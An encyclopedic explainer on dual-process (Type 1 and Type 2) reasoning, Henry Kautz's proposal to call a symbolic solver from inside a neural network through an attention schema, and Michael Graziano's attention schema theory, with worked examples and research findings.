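# Type 2 deliberative reasoning inside neural networks and the attention schema proposal

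## Background: two kinds of reasoning, attention and symbols

Type 2 reasoning is slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24. Psychologists contrast it with Type 1, the quick, effortless judgement people use to recognise a face or finish a familiar phrase. Artificial neural networks, which underlie most of today's AI, learn from examples, and they became good at recognition years before they became good at planning or proof. Researchers disagree about how best to make them reason deliberately. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed putting a program for exact symbolic reasoning inside the network, which would call it through an "attention schema". The term comes from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it. Other researchers want the network to reason through its own internal numerical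 computations, or want a language model to reason in written text and run outside programs when needed.

### Two types of reasoning

The two types are often called System 1 and System 2, labels that the psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced in 1999 and that Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous in 2011. Stanovich has since dropped them. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain that the labels suggest the brain has exactly two systems, whereas Type 1 covers many processes, from emotional reactions to skills that practice has made automatic.

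Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 reasoning by two essential features. It needs working memory, the small store in which a person holds a few items while doing something with them, and it involves "cognitive decoupling", the ability to reason about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run whenever their trigger appears, and they make little demand on working memory. Earlier authors had contrasted the two types as fast and slow, parallel and serial, unconscious and conscious, associative and rule-based, and biased and correct. Evans and Stanovich treat these contrasts as typical correlates, which often but not always occur together.

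Recognising your mother's voice on the telephone is Type 1 reasoning. You cannot hear the voice and choose not to recognise it. For Type 2, the forum essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* gives the example of someone who sees an apple in a tree and wonders how to get it. She imagines throwing a stone and the apple dropping, but she never believes that the real apple has moved, because her mind changes only a working copy of it.

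Some evidence for two distinct processes comes from experiments on logic. In studies from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich describe, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. In one argument, the premises were that nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. 71% of participants accepted this argument, but only 10% accepted one of the same faulty form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich.

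Evans and Stanovich admit that this result alone proves little, since a single process could weigh both influences on an answer. They put more trust in experiments that hurry people or give them something to remember while they reason. Under these burdens, logical accuracy fell and belief influenced answers more. If the burdens had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and both logic and belief would have had less influence. They conclude that Type 1 supplies a default answer, and that Type 2 may or may not intervene.

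### Symbols, vectors and search

A symbol is a discrete item with a fixed identity, such as the station name "Lyon" in a railway timetable. Neural networks instead represent things as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands long. Training tends to place the vectors for similar things close together, so the vector for "Lyon" lies nearer to the one for "Paris" than to the one for "otter". *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) describes this contrast as one between localist representations, where each concept has its own identifier, and distributed representations, where a concept is a pattern of continuous values.

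If one train runs from X to Y and another from Y to Z, a passenger can get from X to Z. This rule works only if both mentions of Y refer to the same station. A program that uses symbols can check this exactly, and the rule then holds for every station, including new ones. A neural network represents stations as vectors, and it must have learned whether two vectors that are 98% similar represent one station or two neighbouring ones. But similarity also lets a network that has learned a lot about Paris make fair guesses about Lyon, whereas the bare symbols for the two cities have nothing in common until someone writes a rule that connects them.

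d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give a very small example, the function f(x) = x, which returns whatever number goes in. A network can learn it from examples. Anyone who knows that this is what the network has learned would rather compute it symbolically, they argue, since the symbolic version is precise and works for any x, however far from the training examples. They grant that approximate reasoning is sometimes more efficient than logical deduction.

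Exactness matters most in combinatorial search, where the number of candidate solutions grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. A hiker choosing which of 20 things to take has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A computer that checks a million a second needs about a second to check them all, but with 60 things it would need more than 36,000 years. Symbolic solvers, the programs for such problems, cope by ruling out many candidates at once. If the tent and the hammock cannot both go, the solver can eliminate a quarter of the 20-item combinations, 262,144 of them, without checking any. The fact must be certain, though, because a wrong exclusion can discard the only solution. This kind of search also resembles the case of the apple in the tree, because the program tries out packings that nobody has packed and has to keep them separate from its record of what is actually in the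 bag.

### Attention in a neural network

In everyday speech attention is something a person pays. In a neural network it is a piece of arithmetic that decides how much each of several vectors contributes to a mixture. For every item, say every word in a sentence, the network computes three vectors. The query stands for the information that would be useful at that position, the key for the kind of information the item has to offer, and the value for the content it passes on. Stacking these vectors into tables Q, K and V gives the standard formula:

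softmax(QK^T/√d)V

QK^T multiplies each query with each key to give a score, which is high when the two match. d is the number of entries in each key vector. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the query (1, 1, 1, 1) is compared with three keys: (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). Multiplying the query by each key position by position and adding the products gives scores of 4, 2 and 0. The vectors have d = 4 entries, so dividing by √d halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the output is their weighted average, roughly (7.6, 3.3). Without the division, the first weight would have been 0.87. Long vectors produce large scores,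 and dividing by √d keeps a single item from taking nearly all the weight.

The output is a blend in which even the worst match contributes its 9%, so the formula doesn't select a discrete item that a rule could use. *Neurosymbolic Systems of Perception and Cognition* (2022), a *Frontiers in Psychology* article by researchers from Cisco and several universities, uses "attention" more broadly, for everything that directs a mind's resources from moment to moment, including the pursuit of goals and the retrieval of memories. It treats the neural-network version as a narrow special case.

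An attention schema is a simplified model of what attention is doing. It is analogous to the body schema, the brain's continually updated model of where the limbs are and how they are moving, which leaves out the individual muscles. An attention schema would similarly record roughly what attention is on and what may follow from that, while a separate process did the attending.

### How Type 2 came to stand for logic

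The link between Type 2 reasoning and symbols predates the current wave of AI. In *Dual-Process Theories, Cognitive Architectures, and Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Models*, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun quotes his 1994 book, which divided the mind into two levels, one working on symbolic representations and the other on "subsymbolic" ones like those in neural networks. His reason was partly practical. Engineers can combine a neural network with a logic program in many ways, and Sun thought the structure of the human mind was a better guide for choosing among them than the needs of a particular task.

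The idea became fashionable around 2019 and 2020 because it seemed to describe a division within AI. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, had made enormous progress in vision and speech. Its networks were quick and associative, but they tended to fail on inputs unlike their training examples. Older symbolic AI used logic, planning and search, which were explicit and exact but depended on people to write the knowledge down. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had used both, with a trained network to suggest moves and a search to look ahead. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, debated in Montréal with Gary Marcus, a critic who wanted hybrid systems that could manipulate abstract knowledge. At the 2020 AAAI conference, a large annual meeting of AI researchers, Kahneman took part in a public conversation with Bengio and two other deep-learning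 pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

Kahneman said that System 2 "does involve certain manipulation of symbols", and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb cite him in support of adding a reasoning layer to deep learning. They also quote his remark that System 1 "certainly knows language", which counts against that argument. Words seem as much like symbols as anything in the mind does, and on Kahneman's account people handle many of them without deliberating.

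Even sympathetic researchers hedged the match between the two systems of thinking and the two schools of AI, which *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) calls "a very loose parallel". *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers games and reinforcement learning, still draws the parallel, and with more confidence. It says that the two systems fit the two schools well and suggest "at least a crude similarity" between artificial and human thought. Language models have meanwhile blurred the match. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that answers straight away is doing System 1 thinking, and the same model working step by step is doing System 2. The model is a neural network with the same kind of representation in both cases, and only its approach to the question differs.

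### Objections to the mapping

Evans and Stanovich list "associative" and "rule-based" among the correlates of the two types of reasoning. Anyone who equates Type 2 with a logic engine therefore mistakes a feature that often accompanies deliberate thought for one that defines it. Evans and Stanovich add that any automatic process a computer can model follows rules in some sense.

David Melnikoff and John Bargh doubt that the features of reasoning fall into two clusters. *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) restates their argument from earlier that year that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control go together, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. The forum essay on working memory collects some of their examples. A skilled typist hits the keys without conscious monitoring but starts typing only on purpose. In another example, a bat and a ball cost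 $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone asked for the ball's price first thinks of 10 cents (the answer is 5). They cannot stop that answer from coming to mind, yet it comes only because they intend to solve the puzzle.

Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied that a dual-process theory needs only one defining contrast, whether or not other features correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature that correlates with nothing predicts nothing. They have a point, and they noted that their opponents still described Type 1 as fast and effortless. But the working-memory definition does make predictions. For example, it predicts that a memory load will impair one kind of answer more than the other, and the logic experiments support this. The dispute therefore discredits the long list of paired features but does much less harm to the working-memory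 definition.

A later criticism also applies to the short definition. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) challenges the assumption that some answers are beyond intuition. In one of the largest studies he cites, time pressure and similar constraints lowered accuracy on a range of classic reasoning problems only from 62% to 52%. In other experiments, people give an immediate answer under pressure and then a considered one, and most of those who end up right were right the first time. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule out brief deliberation before the first answer. The problems are also small, such as choosing between a tray with 1 red marble in 10 and a tray with 9 in 100, so the results give no reason to think that anyone could identify the best of a million rucksacks by intuition.

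The *Frontiers* article disputes the mapping itself, arguing that discussions of the two systems conflate two separate questions: whether knowledge is symbolic or subsymbolic, and whether its processing is automatic or controlled. Learning to ride a bicycle begins as a controlled process and becomes automatic with practice, but it is largely subsymbolic throughout, so processing can be controlled without being symbolic. Symbolic processing can also be automatic, as when a thermostat applies an explicit rule without deliberation.

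The paper also claims that both low-level and high-level cognition mix symbolic and subsymbolic information. It cites experiments in which spoken expectations change people's eye movements, along with signs of symbol-like representations in animals, but calls the evidence "not conclusive". The claim also depends heavily on the paper's definition of "symbolic" as information at a level of abstraction close to verbal description, which is a looser standard than an item that rules can compare exactly. Perception may well be symbolic in this sense without providing anything a solver could use. The paper's separation of the two questions does not depend on this larger claim, and it is the stronger objection to inferring an architecture from the psychology.

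### What an engineer can keep

Even without the mapping, an engineer can use the distinction to decide what to look for in a system that is supposed to deliberate. The system should have somewhere to hold intermediate results, and a way to explore a possibility without treating it as fact or acting on it. Whether to represent these contents as symbols or vectors is a separate choice that depends on the task. Symbols are better suited to exact search over many combinations, while vectors are better suited to recognising the kind of situation.

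A deliberate process can be made up of steps that are not themselves deliberate. The forum essay argues this using 17 × 24. A person who knows at once that 10 × 24 is 240 can store that result, work out that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. Each step is close to automatic, and the deliberation lies in choosing the steps and carrying results from one to the next. On this view, a network might reason through a long problem using only quick steps and a place to store results, although any error would carry into the later steps.

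Something also has to start the deliberation, and psychology offers little help in explaining what. In the usual account, System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when the quick answer conflicts with the considered one. De Neys points out that this is circular, because System 2 could detect the conflict only if it had already worked out the considered answer. Running both systems all the time avoids the circularity but wastes the effort that quick judgement was supposed to save. A machine that reasons slowly only when it needs to must therefore have a signal to start that takes little computation. In Kautz's design, that signal is a goal appearing in the attention schema.

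## Kautz's proposal: a symbolic solver called through an attention schema

Kautz presented the design in *The Third AI Summer* (2020), a lecture at the AAAI conference in New York on 10 February 2020. He gave a version of the lecture, also titled *The Third AI Summer* (2021), at a summer school in Taipei, and published an article based on it in 2022. The title refers to AI's cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment. Kautz dates the first summer to 1948–1966 and the second to 1978–1987, and says the third began with deep learning in 2012.

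Kautz argues that each AI summer left behind ideas worth keeping. Efficient combinatorial search dates from the first. Kautz added to it in 1992, when he and Bart Selman turned planning problems into true-or-false statements, so that a general-purpose solver could find a plan by finding a consistent set of truth values. Deep learning has since contributed representations that capture how similar two concepts are. Kautz's favourite design, which he calls Neuro[Symbolic], would put a search program inside a deep network.

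### Six ways to combine networks and symbols

Kautz sorts systems by how their neural and symbolic parts work together. The square brackets in his notation resemble a function call in a computer program, where the part outside the brackets is in charge and calls the part inside when it needs it. The other five designs are these:

| Kautz's name | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
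| symbolic Neuro symbolic | A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols, but works on vectors in between | Machine translation |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic search calls a network to recognise or evaluate something | AlphaGo |
| Neuro;Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols and hands them to a reasoning program | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures |
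| Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro | Symbolic rules supply the examples from which a network learns | A network that solves integrals |
| Neuro_Symbolic | Symbolic rules serve as templates for structures within the network | Logic Tensor Networks |

Some accounts list five designs because Kautz first presented the last two in the table under one heading, as *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) points out. Later authors often number the designs and call Neuro[Symbolic] "Type 6", a label unrelated to Type 1 and Type 2 reasoning.

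Kautz prefers Neuro[Symbolic] partly because of the weaknesses he sees in the alternatives. A network trained on examples of integration can learn the pattern that x^n becomes x^(n+1)/(n+1), but he notes that nothing guarantees its answers are correct. The pattern fails when n is −1, for instance, where the right answer is a logarithm. He also asks whether networks that use rules as templates could manage "true combinatorial reasoning by cases", in which a program makes an assumption, follows its consequences, and backs up when it meets a contradiction.

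AlphaGo is built to search, so it searches at every move. An animal or a robot spends most of its time perceiving, remembering and acting from habit. Kautz describes deliberate reasoning as rare in ordinary animal life but common in "business AI", which would include jobs such as assigning hundreds of crews to flights. In Neuro[Symbolic], the network would handle everyday behaviour and call the solver on the rare occasions that need it. He hopes the combined system would be better at combinatorial problems than either people or networks alone.

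*Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies*, a set of course slides from Arizona State University, raises the question of whether Neuro[Symbolic] systems are a special case of Neuro;Symbolic ones. Both turn vectors into symbols and pass them to a reasoning program, but they differ in what controls the program and where its answer goes. In a Neuro;Symbolic system, every picture and question goes through the reasoner, and the reasoner's answer is the system's answer. A Neuro[Symbolic] network can keep running without its solver, and when it does call the solver, the answer returns to the network, which determines the next step.

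Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, write the design as a formula:

y = f(x, g(z))

Here g is the symbolic solver, z is the problem it receives, f is the network, x is the network's other input and y is the final output. The formula shows the solver's answer returning to the network, but not where z comes from or what makes the network call g. Kautz's attention schema is supposed to fill those two gaps.

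### From attention to search and back

As the network perceives and acts, its attention moves from one concept to another, and usually nothing further happens. When attention to a concept becomes "very high", a decoder turns the concept's vector into a symbol and enters it in the attention schema. Kautz keeps Graziano's distinction between the schema and attention itself, but also uses the schema to hold the material for the solver.

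Most symbols can enter the attention schema without setting anything off, but a goal triggers deliberate reasoning. Kautz's slides describe this moment in the first person, as "consciously thinking" rather than just perceiving or remembering. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Sarker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) includes both the attention threshold and the goal trigger in its summary of the 2020 lecture, so both were in the proposal from the start.

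The solver then searches over the symbols in the schema. When it finishes, an encoder turns its answer into a form the network can use. In the 2022 article, this can be text, which the network processes like any other input, or marks on the schema. The network can also stop a solver that is taking too long. This would be necessary because a search over a few dozen items can easily take so long that the answer is no longer useful.

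The article also changes how the search begins. Under the rule in the slides, every goal that reaches the schema starts the solver. The article instead makes the network part of a reinforcement learning agent, a system that learns from rewards which actions to take, and starting the solver is one of its possible actions. The agent fills the schema with the problem and then decides whether to start the search. It could learn that some goals are not worth a search, but it would first have to try the solver often enough, on suitable problems, to find out when it helps.

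### The mouse and the maze

Kautz illustrates the design with a mouse that wants some cheese. The decoder sends the solver the symbol Go_To(Cheese), and the solver returns a list of moves that begins Forward(1), Turn left, Forward(3). His slides give no attention weights and no map, but some invented ones make the steps easier to follow. Suppose the threshold for entering the schema is 0.20, and the mouse's attention is divided among five concepts:

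| Concept | Weight when the mouse first smells cheese | Weight a moment later | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese | 0.52 | 0.23 | Cheese |
| Reaching the cheese | 0.12 | 0.29 | Go_To(Cheese) |
| The mouse's own position | 0.13 | 0.22 | Mouse |
| The layout of the maze | 0.14 | 0.21 | Maze |
| A noise outside | 0.09 | 0.05 | Noise |

At first only the cheese is above the threshold. Its symbol enters the schema, but it is not a goal, so the solver stays idle and the mouse is simply smelling cheese. A moment later four concepts are above the threshold, and one of them is the goal of reaching the cheese. The solver starts, using this map:

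```
C  #  #  .
.  .  .  .
.  .  #  M
```

M is the mouse, which faces up the page, C is the cheese, and # marks a wall. The solver labels the mouse's square 0. It labels every open square next to the mouse 1, then every unlabelled open square next to a 1 as 2, and so on. Only the square directly above the mouse gets a 1. After four rounds the solver has labelled every square within four steps of the mouse, and it reaches the cheese only in the fifth, so no shorter route exists. It then follows the labels back from 5 to 0 to recover the route, which it returns as Forward(1), Turn left, Forward(3), Turn right, Forward(1). The solver might instead return its answer as marks on the schema, flagging the five squares that the mouse should cross.

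The example illustrates the interface well but gives little reason to have a solver. A computer can easily find the shortest path through a maze, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of squares. The problem becomes combinatorial if the maze contains 20 pieces of cheese and the mouse wants the shortest route that reaches them all. The mouse could visit them in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and Kautz wants the solver for problems of this sort.

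### The case for full symbols

Kautz considers an alternative in which the schema would hold vectors, perhaps shortened ones, that need no decoding. He mentions work by Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues as an example. He replies that symbols let the system use very efficient algorithms for constraint satisfaction, the task of finding values that obey a set of rules. As evidence, he cites the 200-terabyte proof that Marijn Heule and colleagues produced in 2016 for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem.

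A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule and his colleagues showed that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, a figure with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them one by one.

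As in the hiker's packing problem, a solver has to rule out many candidates at once, and here it does so by working out what each choice forces. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 has to be blue. If 12 is blue too, then 13 has to be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. If a chain of forced choices requires some number to be both red and blue, the solver can eliminate every colouring that starts with the same choices. The 200 terabytes are a record of such steps, which a separate program could check.

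Exactness matters more as searches get longer. A process that gets each step right 99.999% of the time, with nothing to catch its mistakes, has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million steps without an error. Kautz envisions searches of a trillion steps. A network could do better by checking its own work, but the symbolic solver's steps are correct to begin with.

The proof is good evidence that symbolic solvers are powerful, but it doesn't support the rest of the design. Heule and his colleagues translated the problem into symbols themselves and ran the solver as an ordinary program, with no neural network or attention mechanism involved. A network that wrote the problem to a file and ran the same solver externally would get the same proof. Kautz has since argued, in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), that giving a language model such tools is enough for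 a basic integration of the two types of reasoning.

### Three objections and Kautz's replies

Deep learning trains networks by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the final error, tracing the effect back through every step of the computation, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. A symbolic solver interrupts this process. If the decoder becomes a little more confident that a square in the maze is open, the route stays the same until the confidence passes some cut-off, when it may suddenly change. Most small adjustments therefore leave the solver's output unchanged, and the training program cannot calculate which ones would help.

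Kautz accepts this, but replies that nobody would want to trace errors back through a trillion steps of inference anyway. The network can learn from what it sends to the solver and what it gets back, without using gradients. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report his view that expert knowledge does not need to be trainable in this way, and add that the case for trainable reasoning is equally valid when the knowledge is common sense.

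The reply is convincing for the solver, which already follows correct rules and has nothing to learn, but less so for the decoder. A mouse that runs into a wall can tell that something in its schema was wrong, but not which item. A bad result reveals less about each fact as the solver uses more of them.

Another objection is that the solver cannot reason by similarity. Kautz mostly concedes this: he thinks the scheme could be extended to probabilities but probably not to similarity, and replies that he is aiming for expert reasoning, not common sense. The concession is larger than it sounds, because earlier in the same lecture he calls reasoning about similarity vital in most real-world domains and says that probability does not capture it.

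The network can repair some of the damage by using similarity before the solver starts and after it finishes. For example, it can recognise an unfamiliar Gouda as cheese and decode it as the symbol Cheese. The difficulty comes when similarity matters during a search. If every route to the cheese is blocked, a hungry mouse might settle for a nearby hazelnut. The solver can't consider the hazelnut unless somebody has written a rule that one food can replace another. Without one, it can only report failure, and the network has to come up with a new goal and start again.

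A third complaint is that brains do not seem to contain anything like a satisfiability solver. Kautz doesn't claim that they do. He calls the design a step toward superintelligence, not human intelligence, and he regards deep learning as utterly unlike human thought. He says that an octopus's brain is more like a human brain than any deep learning system is, yet deep learning works. This answers the complaint, but it also means that the design can't draw much support from psychology or neuroscience. Brains may have attention schemas, but if the design need not resemble a brain, that is a source of inspiration and not a reason to expect the design to work.

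### What the proposal leaves open

Kautz covered six designs in one lecture, and *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) criticizes some of his explanations as superficial. Anyone who tried to build Neuro[Symbolic] would soon have to make decisions that he does not discuss.

One difficulty is the vocabulary of symbols. Go_To(Cheese) is useful only if the solver has rules for Go_To and the decoder always uses Cheese for the same thing. A designer could list every symbol needed for a maze, but a system that keeps encountering new things would need a way to add symbols and the rules for them.

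The threshold is hard to set because attention weights add up to 1. At most four concepts can exceed a threshold of 0.20, and only one can exceed 0.50, so requiring "very high" attention conflicts with the need to consider several things together. A large network also computes many sets of attention weights at once, usually for words or patches of an image, so the designer would have to decide which weights count as attention to a concept.

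Relations between concepts are a more serious problem. In the maze example, the symbol Maze reached the schema, but the symbol alone contains no information about walls. Even for a maze this small, the solver also needs a dozen facts: the nine connections between neighbouring open squares, the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and the direction the mouse is facing. An attention weight measures how much something matters at the moment, not which squares are next to each other.

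Decoding mistakes are serious because the solver does not check its input, and its exactness covers only the steps from the schema to the answer. If the decoder wrongly marked the square to the right of the cheese as open, the solver would find two five-step routes and might choose the one that goes through the wall. The mouse would then hit the wall even though the solver had made no reasoning error.

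Finally, the system has to recognise a goal. A mouse watching another mouse head for the cheese may attend closely to the idea of reaching it without intending to go there itself. The decoder would have to distinguish intending to do something from only thinking about it, and attention could be high in both cases. Many goals also need no deliberation. A mouse can follow a familiar route from habit, but under the rule in the slides its goal would start a search every time. The agent in the 2022 article could learn not to call the solver then, which is a good reason to prefer that version.

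### Has anyone built one?

Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) quickly took up the idea in *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing*, proposing a research programme towards Neuro[Symbolic] systems. They based it on graph neural networks, which represent things as points joined by links and pass information along the links. They suggested adding attention to these networks. In December 2020 d'Avila Garcez and Lamb concluded that a full system for combinatorial reasoning "does not exist yet".

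They did cite some partial efforts, including a network that learns to predict whether a logical formula has a solution and another that learns to predict whether a travelling salesman can visit a set of cities within a given distance. Neither network calls a solver, so they bring the goal closer only if the network is supposed to do the symbolic reasoning itself. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb do describe the goal as a fully integrated system, but Kautz's own summary, "true symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine", fits that reading and a network with a separate solver equally well. This ambiguity accounts for some of the later disagreement about whether examples exist.

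Sarker and colleagues searched for examples more systematically. They reviewed the papers published at five leading AI conferences from 2011 to 2020 and found 43 that combined neural and symbolic methods, all but three from 2017 or later. They sorted these into the five categories of the original lecture. Four categories received between 9 and 13 papers each, and Neuro[Symbolic] received none. This did not surprise them, because Kautz had presented Neuro[Symbolic] as a goal for future research. The result is only a rough guide, since they left out workshops and smaller conferences and found some of Kautz's descriptions ambiguous. But *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021), which sorted a different selection of systems, also placed none in this category.

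Some later surveys do list an example, though none has an attention schema in which a goal starts a search. *Towards Cognitive AI Systems* (2024) lists graph neural networks with attention. Lamb and colleagues had put graph neural networks in Kautz's first category, ordinary deep learning, so almost the same technology has appeared at both ends of his classification. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) lists ZeroC, a system that recognises new concepts by representing them as graphs of simpler ones. ZeroC fits that survey's definition, a neural system that uses symbolic models as a subroutine, but recognising a concept is a different task from deliberate search towards a goal.

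In *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues describe Kautz's classification as the main one in the field and mark Neuro[Symbolic] as rare. They point to a related system, Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question into formal logic and a solver finds the answer. Logic-LM covers more of Kautz's design than ZeroC does, because it turns a problem into symbols, including relations, and passes them to an exact solver. But it lacks the distinctive part of the design, because the model translates the question as a fixed step, not in response to high attention to a concept or the appearance of a goal.

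Two reviews from 2026 still find the category almost or entirely empty. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), which covers systems that predict when machines will fail, reports "few to no examples" and notes that most robots and self-driving vehicles use the reverse arrangement, with a symbolic program in charge and networks inside it. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, November 2026) calls Neuro[Symbolic] a "theoretical ideal" and repeats an earlier claim that no existing framework has achieved it.

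## Graziano's theory: a model of attention that serves to control it

Every brain receives far more information than it can process in depth, so it must keep its attention on whatever matters for the current task. Attention schema theory (AST), which Graziano first proposed in 2011, concerns this problem and does not involve a solver.

### What the schema contains

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe attention as a competition among signals in the brain. When the signal for an apple wins, it suppresses its rivals and gains more influence over memory and behaviour. A flash of light can win because it is bright, while a person's goals can favour something dull. The brain has to control this competition despite disturbances, much as it has to control an arm that somebody may bump.

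The brain relies on the body schema, its model of the body, to control the arm, and control suffers when that model is wrong. Someone who keeps the left hand under a table for a few minutes has trouble pointing to its exact position with the right. If something nudges a hand forward and the body schema isn't updated, the next reach for a cup may go too far and knock it over. According to attention schema theory (AST), the brain needs a model of attention for the same reason, to control it well.

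According to Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, this model represents the basic properties of attention and its current state, and predicts how attention will shift and affect other mental processes. When someone is reading in a café, the model might represent that their attention is on the page, that a nearby conversation is likely to capture it, and that the sentence will then make no sense to them. It would not include any information about neurons or competing signals.

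Graziano and Webb stress that the schema is a description, not a set of instructions. A visual model of a coffee cup is equally useful for picking the cup up, reaching past it or tossing a penny into it. A description of where attention is directed could likewise help the brain keep it there, move it or resist a distraction.

### Does a good controller need a model?

Wilterson and Graziano call it a general principle of engineering that any good controller needs a model of what it controls. The classic argument comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*. They consider a system with states S, a regulator with responses R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

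H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose gusts of wind push a car left half the time and right half the time. The driver corrects every push to the left but only half of the pushes to the right. The car stays in its lane 75% of the time and drifts 25% of the time, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the driver corrects every push, the entropy falls to 0.

The proof generalises this example. If a regulator's responses to one state lead to different outcomes, it can always reduce the entropy by favouring the response whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state. Several responses may produce that outcome, but the simplest regulator uses just one of them. Its behaviour is a fixed mapping from states to responses, h: S → R. The driver's mapping is to steer right when pushed left and to steer left when pushed right.

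The theorem uses "model" to mean only this mapping. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 essay on the proof, points out that a regulator that merely copied the state of a complicated system would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so it doesn't need to reconstruct it. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex".

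Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, can be interpreted as having a single unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. The theorem also applies to regulators whose beliefs change with the evidence, like those of a detective eliminating suspects, so it cannot show which kind a brain's control of its attention more closely resembles.

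The 2021 essay gives four conditions that together force a regulator to store a real model. The regulator must make optimal decisions, its information must arrive in stages, its storage must be limited, and later information must determine which of many tasks it faces. Attention plausibly meets the last three. The brain has to keep track of where its attention has been, has limited room to do so, and may next need to hold, move or divide it. But evolution only required brains to control attention well enough, and an adequate controller can store less information than an optimal one.

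Even a real model need not be a separate part of the system. Conant and Ashby allow that it may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". A neural network could learn how attention tends to shift and spread that knowledge across its connections, without any one part representing it explicitly. Wilterson and Graziano expect the predictive side of their own artificial agent's schema to be implicit in this way. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, also conclude from simulations that hints about the state of attention can be enough to control it. The engineering argument makes it likely that a brain with good control of its attention has information about it, but gives no reason to expect that information to take the form of a list of readable symbols.

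### Attending to something without being aware of it

In AST, being aware of an apple means having a model in which one's attention is on the apple. This makes the theory testable, because people can attend to things without being aware of them. In those cases, attention should still work, but the brain should control it poorly, as it would a numb arm.

Graziano and Webb cite two earlier experiments that fit this prediction. In a 1997 study by McCormick, a cue on one side of a screen meant the target would probably appear on the other. Participants could shift their attention to the other side when they noticed the cue, but otherwise their attention stayed on the cue's side. In a 2006 study by Tsushima and colleagues, moving dots at the edge of the display interfered most with a letter task when the motion was too weak to notice. This result is hard to explain if awareness merely accompanies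 a stronger signal.

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, then tested three predictions of the theory. In the first experiment, 75 people saw a white spot for about 50 milliseconds on the left or right of a screen, followed by a ring on each side. Rings that appeared immediately usually hid the spot, and participants reported seeing it on 30% of those trials, compared with 80% when the rings came 50 milliseconds later. A tilted line then crossed one of the rings, and participants had to report which way it leaned.

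The spot did not predict where the line would appear, but it attracted attention, so people tended to respond faster when the line appeared on the same side. The size of this advantage was the measure of attention, taken at five delays from 165 to 590 milliseconds after the spot appeared. Attention to the spot stayed fairly steady across the delays when the timing let people see it, but fluctuated when the timing hid it. At 270 milliseconds, attention was stronger in the hidden condition than in the visible one, although the two conditions did not differ significantly on average.

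The second experiment repeated the task with 75 new participants, but nobody asked them whether they had seen the spot, so they had no reason to attend to it. Attention normally avoids the location of an irrelevant stimulus for a short time, an effect called inhibition of return. This effect appeared at 485 milliseconds when the spot was visible, but not when the rings hid it. In the third experiment, 26 people identified letters that appeared 50 milliseconds after a tiny dot, which they noticed only some of the time. The dot's contrast affected their attention more when they missed the dot.

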